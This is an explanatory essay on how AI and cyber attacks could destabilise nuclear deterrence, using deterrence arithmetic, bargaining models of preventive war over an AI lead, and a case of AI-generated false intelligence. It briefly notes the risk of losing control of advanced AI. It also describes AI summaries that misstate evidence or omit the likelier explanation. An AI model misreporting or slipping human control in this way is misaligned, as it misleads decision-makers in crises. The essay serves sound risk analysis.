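# AI, Cyber Attack and Nuclear Weapons as a Trigger of Civilisational Breakdown in Long-Run Scenarios

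## Nuclear deterrence, cyber operations, AI and scenarios: the basic ideas

Advances in artificial intelligence (AI), together with cyber attacks, could in principle upset relations between nuclear-armed powers and lead to a war that brings down present-day civilisation. Researchers in security policy study the early part of that path, where new tools affect nuclear forces and the people who command them. Writers of long-run scenarios, who sketch how the coming decades might go, must decide how much attention to give a sudden disaster of this kind compared with slower changes, such as the decay of institutions. Both discussions rest on a few ideas from Cold War nuclear strategy.

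### Deterrence between two states

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect more harm than gain from it. In nuclear deterrence that harm is retaliation, so a state that wants to deter needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear first strike. An attacker that hopes to escape retaliation has to target the opponent's nuclear weapons. Strategists use the term counterforce for attacks on these weapons and their command system rather than on cities.

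In a hypothetical example, states A and B each have 100 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it targets. If A fires all its missiles at B's silos, A has none left, while about 20 of B's survive and can hit 20 of A's cities. Neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation, a condition called crisis stability.

If every missile now carries three warheads, A can aim two at each of B's silos using only 67 missiles. If misses are independent, a silo escapes both warheads one time in 25, so B keeps about 4 missiles with 12 warheads, while A still has 33 missiles with 99. Suppose A's leaders think B will attack with probability *p*, and care only about how many warheads land on their own cities. They can expect 12 if they strike first and an average of 99*p* if they wait, because B would have 99 left if it struck first.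 Striking first looks better once *p* exceeds 12/99, or about 12 per cent. B's leaders can make the same calculation, and A's leaders know it, which raises *p* on both sides even though neither wants a war.

If each state moves half its missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find, B keeps about 52 missiles with 156 warheads after the same kind of attack, while A holds back 198 warheads. The threshold rises to 156/198, or 79 per cent. The real figure would be higher, since a country hit by 156 warheads is hardly better off than one hit by 198. The same reasoning also weakens the unstable case, because leaders may find the loss of 12 cities as unacceptable as the loss of 99, in which case even four surviving missiles would deter an attack. The number of surviving missiles needed for deterrence depends on what leaders will risk, which cannot be calculated.

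A new technology can therefore matter before anyone uses it. If A learned to track B's submarines or block B's launch orders, the two states would move back towards the 12 per cent case, and B's suspicion that A had learned to do so could have much the same effect. Even without a crisis, one state's growing advantage also gives the other a motive for preventive attack, which means attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

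### From a sensor reading to a launch order

To retaliate after a nuclear attack, a state needs missiles that survived it and a working system of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the sensors, people, communication links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and transmit the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American NC3 system comprises about 250 ground, space and airborne systems.

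*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes and ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight. The American warning system uses two independent sources based on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one type of sensor alone is not mistaken for an attack. The assessment goes to a conference of the President and senior advisers. According to the US Department of Defense, only the President can authorise nuclear use. The order then goes to silos, bombers and submarines as an authenticated "emergency action message". *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) lists one more function, lasting control over surviving forces, which is necessary for second-strike capability.

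All this may have to happen quickly. Land-based missiles would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near its coast perhaps in half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces. If the President wanted to launch before the warheads landed, every step would have to be finished in that time. Analysts cited in the 2024 edition put the President's own share at less than ten minutes. The deadline applies only to a launch under attack, and a government confident that its submarines and command links will survive can wait to respond.

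NC3 has to satisfy what Cortino and Murphy call an "always/never" requirement. A valid order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without the President's authority. These demands conflict because each added check against a mistaken launch is another point where a genuine order could stall. An adversary could try to violate either part of the requirement, by blocking an order or by creating a false reason to give one. Faults can also create a false reason without any adversary, as past false alarms showed.

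### What cyber operations and AI add

Cyber operations can be used to spy, disrupt or deceive. A spy copies data from a network, such as the location of forces, and leaves the network running. But a defender who finds an intruder cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

Disruption stops a system from working. Wan's example in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk* is the operation against Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network on the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which cut broadband access and hit infrastructure across Ukraine. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed it to Moscow. Deception puts false information in front of people or machines. Wan's example is the wave of AI-generated content that circulated in public during the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. False data inside a warning system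 would be far more dangerous, although to deceive the American system it would have to be consistent across two kinds of sensor.

AI is relevant in three ways. It can sift intelligence and find targets, including the mobile missiles and submarines that second-strike capability depends on. It can help people attack or defend networks, often with the same skill, because someone who finds a flaw can exploit it or repair it. It can also advise decision-makers by summarising a situation, ranking options or predicting what an opponent will do. *Averting AI Armageddon*, from the American think tank CNAS, divides the subject by what AI affects (nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3; the nuclear balance; and conventional systems whose use carries nuclear risk). It argues that the danger in a given case depends on the role of humans, whether the AI system becomes a single point of failure,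 and whether AI favours attack or defence.

Public debate has concentrated on whether a machine could launch a weapon by itself. American policy is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. The general who until recently led US Strategic Command said that it would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping that rule. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or means of accountability for it. A President with sole authority still decides on the basis of information on a screen, and Kimball warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement (automation bias).

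Some arguments depend on much stronger AI than today's. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Kimball quotes leading technologists who warned in July 2026 that "they could be close to automating AI research". If one country automated AI research first, others might have little time to respond.

Wan worries less about AI inside NC3 than about entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. The American Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, for example, carry communications for both. An enemy who attacked them to win a conventional battle would also be attacking the nuclear command system, and Washington would have to guess the intention. Recent wars have come close to this. In June 2025 Ukraine damaged more than 40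 Russian strategic bombers in a drone attack. A month earlier, India had attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). India and Pakistan both took steps to avoid escalation, and neither war went nuclear.

### Breakdown, extinction and recoverable disaster

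Civilisational breakdown is a large and lasting loss of the organisational, technical, economic and institutional capacities that sustain present-day global society. This definition follows *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which calls such a loss "collapse". The definition is functional, meaning that it depends on what societies can still do, which a death toll alone does not show. The paper sets no numerical threshold. Anyone applying the term has to name the functions that matter, measure how much of them has been lost, and specify what would count as restoring them.

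Extinction is a separate outcome, in which no one survives. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a war could wreck global institutions but leave large populations alive. Extinction would require some further mechanism that kills all the survivors.

Recoverable disasters are at the other end of the range. A war that killed tens of millions but left power grids, trade and government working across most of the world would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not be a breakdown. The boundary is blurred because recovery can be slow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that capacities could stay depressed for generations while recovery remained possible. Such a case counts as a breakdown because the loss is large and lasting. Calling it irreversible requires additional evidence about why survivors could never rebuild.

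### Scenarios, forecasts, triggers and slow drivers

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could unfold, usually one of a set and usually without a probability. A forecast gives the probability of a defined event by a stated date. Readers often confuse the two. A scenario in which two powers fight over AI in 2035 may be useful to a planner even if its probability is one in a thousand, and including it in a set of four does not make its probability one in four. Outcomes over many questions can show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but they can hardly prove a scenario wrong. Scenario writers call improbable events with very large effects "wild cards" and keep them outside the main scenarios. They may treat nuclear war as a wild card because they think it is unlikely, or only because it would end every storyline at the same point.

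A trigger is a sudden event that starts a breakdown. A slow driver is a condition that builds up over years or decades, such as institutional decay or the gradual spread of a technology. A slow driver can make a trigger more likely by raising its hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. At a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance of the event within 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If the decay of treaties and crisis hotlines had raised the rate to 2 per cent, the chance would be about 45 per cent. A historian could then correctly attribute the resulting war both to the crisis that started it and to the decades in which the hotlines fell out of use.

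### The chain from invention to breakdown

The claim that AI and cyber operations could trigger a breakdown has four links: a technical change, then a crisis or attack, then nuclear use, then breakdown. Any of them can fail. The technical change may arrive slowly, or reach all the great powers at about the same time. A crisis may pass, as most have. Leaders may hold back at the last moment because they expect retaliation. A nuclear war may end after a few weapons are used, or leave enough of the world intact for recovery. Whether it does depends partly on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause.

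The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first link multiplied by the probability of each later link, given that the earlier ones have happened. With purely illustrative values of 50, 20, 10 and 30 per cent, the product is 0.3 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki insist, for every pathway of this kind, that evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. For example, an AI system's ability to break into a well-defended network is evidence about the first link, but not about whether a president would then launch. The product also does not measure how much AI adds to the danger, because nuclear wars can start without AI. Measuring that would require comparing the risk with and without the technical change.

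There are four competing views on whether and how AI, cyber attack and nuclear weapons could together cause civilisational breakdown. Some people think a sudden AI breakthrough would upset the nuclear balance, either by giving one power the means to disarm its rivals or by making them fear that it will soon have those means. Others think today's tools are dangerous enough, because errors and false information could lead people who have to decide quickly into a war that nobody chose. Defenders of deterrence reply that enough weapons will survive any attack to keep leaders from starting one. A fourth group thinks the slow weakening of institutions and of restraints between states matters more than any invention.

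### The nuclear setting in December 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that these stockpiles had grown by roughly 130 warheads in a year. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

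The American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, are without a treaty cap for the first time in more than half a century, according to Croucher (2026) in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier but kept observing the limits and offered to do so for another year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. President Trump turned the offer down.

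China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. SIPRI estimates it at around 620 warheads, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, at about 600. The total has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Many in Washington read this as a rapid push for parity, but Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the size of the force has followed its leaders' judgement of who their main adversary is. Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile, and Beijing cites that gap as its reason for refusing three-way talks on reductions.

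The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable for the dialogue (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). No negotiations on nuclear limits are under way in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Eight days before the summit, The Moscow Times's *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails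 for AI were good, but the declaration does not mention AI.

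## The case that a sudden AI breakthrough would upset the balance between great powers

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that if one country's AI improved quickly enough, its rivals might expect to be at its mercy within months, and might go to war or put their missiles on hair-trigger alert while they still could. The paper builds on *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Both papers are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and the far more capable superintelligence that might follow. Some people expect such AI to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate every other state.

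The papers argue against racing to build AGI because a country that races faces a "triple risk": it could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They argue that a race could provoke war because rivals may not know who is ahead, may fear a fast shift in power, and may fear losing their ability to retaliate.

### Rivals who cannot tell who is ahead

States can use satellites and inspectors to count each other's missiles and aircraft, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting", and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that satellite images show roughly how much computing power a data centre has, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting AI is. Capabilities become even harder to judge if companies keep their best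 models to themselves for longer. Rivals may also misjudge who controls those models. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

When two states disagree about their relative strength, both may expect to do well in a war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to far more than 100 per cent, so at least one was wrong. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a mere claim of strength and revealing the Japanese war plan would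 have ruined it.

A government that had secretly broken into a rival's command network could not prove it without showing the rival what to repair. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems.

Better intelligence would reduce this danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that China could probably obtain it because American AI projects are unlikely to keep its spies out. But a war can start even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

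### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some division of the disputed goods that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon identifies the commitment problem as one reason rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain, because no higher authority will enforce it. Once stronger, it can demand more, and its rival will have to give way. A rival that foresees this may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

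In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. It need not expect a later attack, and neither side has to be unusually aggressive or misjudge the other.

German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But nobody could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have been tempted to press its advantage. This problem made German leaders much more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. Fearon does not claim that the problem alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

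Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the argument to AGI. They think preventive war is especially plausible if a country's rivals refuse or are unable to promise in advance that they won't use AGI to dominate it. Ordinary treaties have some force because a state that breaks them loses trade and allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to fear either loss.

### A worked example

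Suppose a declining state D and a rising state R are dividing a benefit worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. If D fights now it wins with probability *q*. If it waits, its chance of winning a war next period is *q*₂. The winner takes the whole benefit in every period from then on. D values a benefit next period at *d* times the same benefit today, so a benefit of 1 in every period is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *d*). Fighting costs D an amount *c* in every period, which stands for lasting damage. Fighting now is therefore worth

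(*q* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

If D waits, the most R can give it this period is the whole benefit, worth 1. From next period R is stronger and will offer only just enough to keep D from fighting. D can then expect no more than a war next period would bring, which is (*q*₂ − *c*)/(1 − *d*), multiplied by *d* because it comes one period later. Even if R is as generous as it can be today, D attacks if

(*q* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *d*(*q*₂ − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

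Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

*d*(*q* − *q*₂) > (1 − *d*)(1 − *q* + *c*).

The left side is what D loses by being weaker from the next period onwards, and the right side is the most it can gain from one more period of peace. The condition is equivalent to Fearon's, except that he counts the cost of war as a single sum.

With the purely illustrative values *d* = 0.9, *q* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, fighting now is worth (0.6 − 0.1)/0.1, or 5, to D. If D's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 next period, waiting is worth at most 1, so D attacks. To prevent this, R would have to give D five times the whole benefit of the current period, which is more than R has.

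If the same decline happens in ten steps of 0.05, fighting at the start is still worth 5 to D, but waiting one period is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.1)/0.1, or 5.05. R can keep the peace by giving D 95 per cent of the first period's benefit, and can keep it at every later step by giving D a smaller share. D ends up just as weak as in the sudden case, but without a war. At the start, R can prevent war only if the decline in the first period is no more than about 0.056.

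D may attack even if it is not sure that the sudden fall is coming. If there is a one-off chance that its probability of winning will drop by 0.5 next period, and otherwise nothing will change, D attacks once that chance exceeds one in nine. When war does little damage, D will attack on even a fairly weak suspicion.

The example assumes that each state acts as a single rational decision-maker, judges gambles by their average payoff, and knows both probabilities. It also assumes that war settles the dispute for good, that R cannot give away part of its strength, and that no third party can guarantee a deal. The formula requires *q*₂ to be at least *c*, since otherwise D would gain nothing by fighting next period and R could take everything. Real governments violate all these assumptions to some degree. Leaders disagree with each other, and they rarely know when a rival will overtake them or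 by how much.

### Why speed matters more than the size of the change

Powell (2006) generalised this result in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left to share after each side has received what it could get by fighting. If a large shift happens slowly, the rising state has time to compensate its rival in instalments.

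Large and rapid shifts in economic power are "exceedingly rare", according to Monteiro and Debs (2018) in *An Economic Theory of War*, but an intelligence explosion could make them more common. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, suggest that a lead of several months in AI could bring a massive strategic advantage. They warn that such an "AI Gap" could prompt strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure.

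Nuclear forces change slowly compared with AI. Generous and colleagues note that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI found a weakness in such a system, its owner might be unable to fix it in time. Generous and colleagues think the United States could probably keep some ability to retaliate by constantly developing new kinds of weapon, but this would risk a destabilising arms race.

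Taiwan poses a related problem because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Fearon and Powell both analyse disputes over territory that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. A state that concedes such territory is weaker in every later negotiation. If chips decide who leads in AI, control of Taiwan's factories is a somewhat similar source of power. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

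### What nuclear retaliation changes

The worked example assumed that war does little damage. If *c* = 10 instead, nuclear retaliation inflicts a loss on D of ten times the whole disputed benefit in every period. The right side of the condition becomes 0.1 × (0.4 + 10), or 1.04. The left side cannot exceed 0.54, even if D's chance of winning falls to zero, so no decline is steep enough to make an attack worthwhile. Fighting now is worth −94 to D, while D can always give in and receive nothing, which is worth 0.

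D regains its motive to attack only if a first strike could prevent R's retaliation. Suppose the war itself reduces D's payoff by 0.1 per period, as before, and retaliation reduces it by a further 10 with probability *r*. Fighting is then worth 5 − 100*r*, and waiting is worth at most 1. D attacks only if *r* is below 4 per cent, so it must be more than 96 per cent confident of disarming R. The case for preventive nuclear war therefore depends on whether an attacker could find and destroy enough of its rival's hidden forces.

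A further difficulty for this argument is that D would need to be able to disarm R with the forces D has now, before R's breakthrough. The breakthrough would give R the power to disarm D, which would worsen D's future without making an attack today any safer. D might instead try something smaller, such as sabotage or a strike on R's data centres, and gamble that R would not respond with nuclear weapons.

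R could also have a motive to attack. Suppose its AI lets it disarm D, but it expects D to catch up within a year or two. R could then fight now with few losses, and would expect its chances to get worse if it waited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, which they give as a reason to doubt that any country could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. The risk of theft does make a disarming capability less likely, but it would also give a country that had one a reason to use it quickly.

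The calculation also assumes that the worst outcome of peace is a loss of influence. A government might fear a worse outcome that Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which another country uses an AI advantage to undermine its survival. Suppose D sees a 20 per cent chance that R will destroy it from next period on, with damage as great as nuclear retaliation, and believes that war would remove this danger. Waiting is then worth at most −17, and D attacks if the chance of retaliation is below 22 per cent. Fear for its survival can therefore make a government accept a much higher risk of nuclear war, although it would still need good odds of escaping retaliation.

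Rendall and colleagues themselves have doubts about preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to eliminate a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

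### Haste without a disarming capability

A state can become dangerous merely because it suspects that its missiles are vulnerable, as in the earlier missile example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about the search for hidden missiles and submarines, about fast autonomous weapons that might attack command systems or the nuclear weapons themselves, and about military AI that leaves less time for judgement. They add that the impression that an adversary could find the weapons might be enough to undermine deterrence. A government with that impression would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

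Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that unfounded worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". They acknowledge that Fearon (2025) expected countermeasures to defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, but reply that leaders act on their fears whether or not engineers share them. A weaker state might also automate launch decisions so that it would retaliate even if its leaders died. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

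Powell shows how this fear relates to the commitment problem. When striking first brings an advantage, a state that chooses to negotiate shifts power to its opponent by giving it the chance to strike first. Suppose war destroys a share *L* of everything at stake, and both states care a great deal about the future. No settlement is then stable if a state's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when struck first by more than *L*/(1 − *L*). If war destroys 20 per cent, a gap of more than 25 percentage points rules out a stable settlement. If war destroys more than half, no gap is large enough, since the gap cannot exceed 100 points. Nuclear war between intact arsenals would destroy well over half, but leaders who believed that a first strike would spare them most of the damage would estimate a much lower *L*.

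Fearon is cautious about how often this logic causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology and became concerned about the advantage only late in the crisis. He thinks it more plausible that such beliefs narrow the range of acceptable deals and so make other disputes harder to settle. An exaggerated fear of AI would probably make a crisis over something else more dangerous in the same way.

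### Why governments might race anyway

If a breakthrough is this dangerous, governments have a reason not to rush towards one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an American race to superintelligence rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that these assumptions also imply a heightened risk of great-power conflict. A government that expects to gain such an advantage should also expect its rivals to try to prevent it.

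Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the incentives to race as a simple game between two countries. Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign lower payoffs to both countries racing, because of the risk of catastrophe, and to one country racing alone, because a decisive advantage may be out of reach.

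| Outcome | Payoffs as advocates of racing see them | After counting catastrophic risks | After also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Only the order of the numbers matters. In the last column, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, since 1 is more than 0. These payoffs alone therefore do not make restraint safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likto race. Rendall and colleagues think this is possible because China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though it may feel compelled to if Washington keeps describing AI development as a race.

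### Could the two sides bargain or verify?

Both sides would prefer a deal to a war, so the leading country could promise restraint and try to make the promise believable. Patell and Guest explore this option for the United States and find it difficult when a rival is certain that America will gain overwhelming power. A penalty for breaking the promise might seem large today but be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Officials and their aims also change, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of how later leaders will act.

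Uncertainty makes it easier to reassure a rival. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one to destroy anyone, and it may also expect to catch up. Patell and Guest argue that modest reassurance could then be enough to keep it from attacking. This is a fair reply to the strongest versions of the commitment argument, which assume that everyone can see the shift coming. It works best when the rival would lose a lot by going to war. In the example where war brings only small losses, D attacked if the chance of sudden decline was above one in nine, so reassurance would have to bring D's estimate below that.

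The states could also bargain over the sources of power. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals take compensating territory. With AI, the leading state could share its technology or agree with its rival on a common pace of development. Such an offer has to look fair to the country that is behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, according to work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

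A treaty could remove the motive for war by slowing AI development rather than stopping it. In the worked example, it would only have to turn one fall of 0.5 into ten falls of 0.05. But the parties would need to verify the pace, which is difficult because AI is hard to count. Inspectors can check a limit on deployed missiles by looking at the missiles. A limit on AI could cover chips and large data centres, which are visible, but better algorithms can raise capability without any added hardware. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring required, and they expect algorithmic progress eventually to let countries build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

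Verification only detects violations, so an agreement also needs enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that enforcement would have to be very strong, and might have to respond to quite small breaches, because a small breach could lead to a decisive advantage. They found few concrete proposals for it. Rendall and colleagues say AI itself might help by monitoring arms control agreements and perhaps letting states make binding commitments. If that technology arrived before the shift in power, it would directly reduce the commitment problem.

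## The case that today's AI and cyber tools are dangerous enough

Some writers worry more about mistakes than about a government starting a war to prevent an AI breakthrough, and they think the tools that could cause such mistakes already exist. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war just by worsening the ordinary errors people make in a crisis, without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending harm. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender likewise argue that policymakers pay too much attention to superintelligence and too little to unreliable AI in high-stakes settings.

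On this view, the destructive power comes from existing arsenals. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compared two ways in which military AI might cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause one soon, because they cost too much compared with existing weapons of mass destruction. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. An intrusion that damages nothing can still frighten the people who find it, so the argument does not require cyber tools that could disable an arsenal.

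### How a crisis could go wrong

Suppose states A and B are in a confrontation, and A's technicians discover that B has broken into a network that carries data from A's warning satellites. The network serves both A's nuclear forces and its defences against conventional missiles. B's spies only wanted to know how well A could see B's short-range missiles, but A cannot be sure of that, because the same access would let B blind the system. A also knows that some states plan to stop missiles before they launch. The United States has an approach it calls "left of launch", which includes cyberattacks and sabotage, as The New Republic reported in June 2026.

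Before discovering the intrusion, A's analysts put the chance that B was preparing a nuclear attack at 1 per cent. They would expect to find such an intrusion in 90 per cent of cases where B was preparing an attack and in 30 per cent of cases where it was not. The discovery therefore triples the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3 per cent. If the analysts reported this accurately, they would tell A's leaders that B is probably spying.

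Three agencies now report the intrusion separately, and an AI system summarises their reports for A's leaders. If it treats the reports as independent evidence, it triples the odds three times, to 27:99, or about 21 per cent. The summary describes "multiple indications of attack preparation" and leaves out the more likely explanation. In the earlier example of two vulnerable missile forces, striking first looked better once the chance of an enemy attack passed about 12 per cent. Counting one ambiguous fact three times has put A's estimate above that level, although no sensor failed and nobody planted false data.

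A's leaders could ask where the three reports came from if they had a day to decide, but they may not ask if they fear that their warning satellites will go blind within minutes. The crisis could get worse even if they launch nothing. They might send mobile missiles out of their bases as a precaution, and B, which knows that its intrusion was only espionage, would see A preparing its nuclear forces for no apparent reason. Slovic and Lin use a similar example, in which AI correctly detects moving missile launchers and a worried official draws the alarming conclusion.

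The sequence could stop at any step. B might admit the intrusion over a hotline, or A's leaders might trust their submarines and wait. The whole sequence is unlikely in any one crisis, but crises recur and many agencies use the same cheap tool, so the error has many chances to happen. Nobody has a good estimate of how much this adds to the risk. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* treats poorer information for leaders as one route to nuclear war, and lists questions to answer before judging how much that route matters.

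### Why entanglement makes attacks ambiguous

The shared network in this example is a case of entanglement. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) explains how a conventional war could turn nuclear because nuclear and conventional forces share warning and communication systems. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and also help defend against conventional ones. Russia or China would therefore have a good military reason to attack the satellites in a conventional war.

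Acton describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use. Washington might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack, which he calls "misinterpreted warning". Or it might judge the attack correctly but fear that, without the satellites, it could no longer limit the damage from a later nuclear strike, and so feel pressure to act while it still could, a period Acton calls the "damage-limitation window". Finally, a state that feared for the survival of its nuclear forces might use them before it lost them, a problem known as crisis instability. In the last two cases, better intelligence about the enemy's present intentions would not remove the pressure, because losing the system matters whatever the attacker intended.

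Cyber operations make the problem worse because an attacker may not know what a network is used for. A missile crew can usually tell that its target is a radar station, but malicious software can spread from a conventional system to a nuclear one that the attacker never meant to touch.

AI could also draw nuclear and conventional forces closer together. In October 2024, the commander of American nuclear forces praised AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", as quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). His successor called AI "integral" to the command's mission in March 2026. Experts interviewed for Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) said that decisions about nuclear and conventional targets were becoming harder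 to separate.

Acton's argument is about incentives, and no war has yet fully tested it. Russia made no nuclear response to Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on its bombers, but the bombers were only one part of its arsenal, and an attack on its warning system would have left Moscow less sure of what was coming next.

### Over-reliance on machine advice

A false intelligence report almost led the United States to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, saying that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly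 concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

The analyst then used AI to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like normal analysis. Military aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

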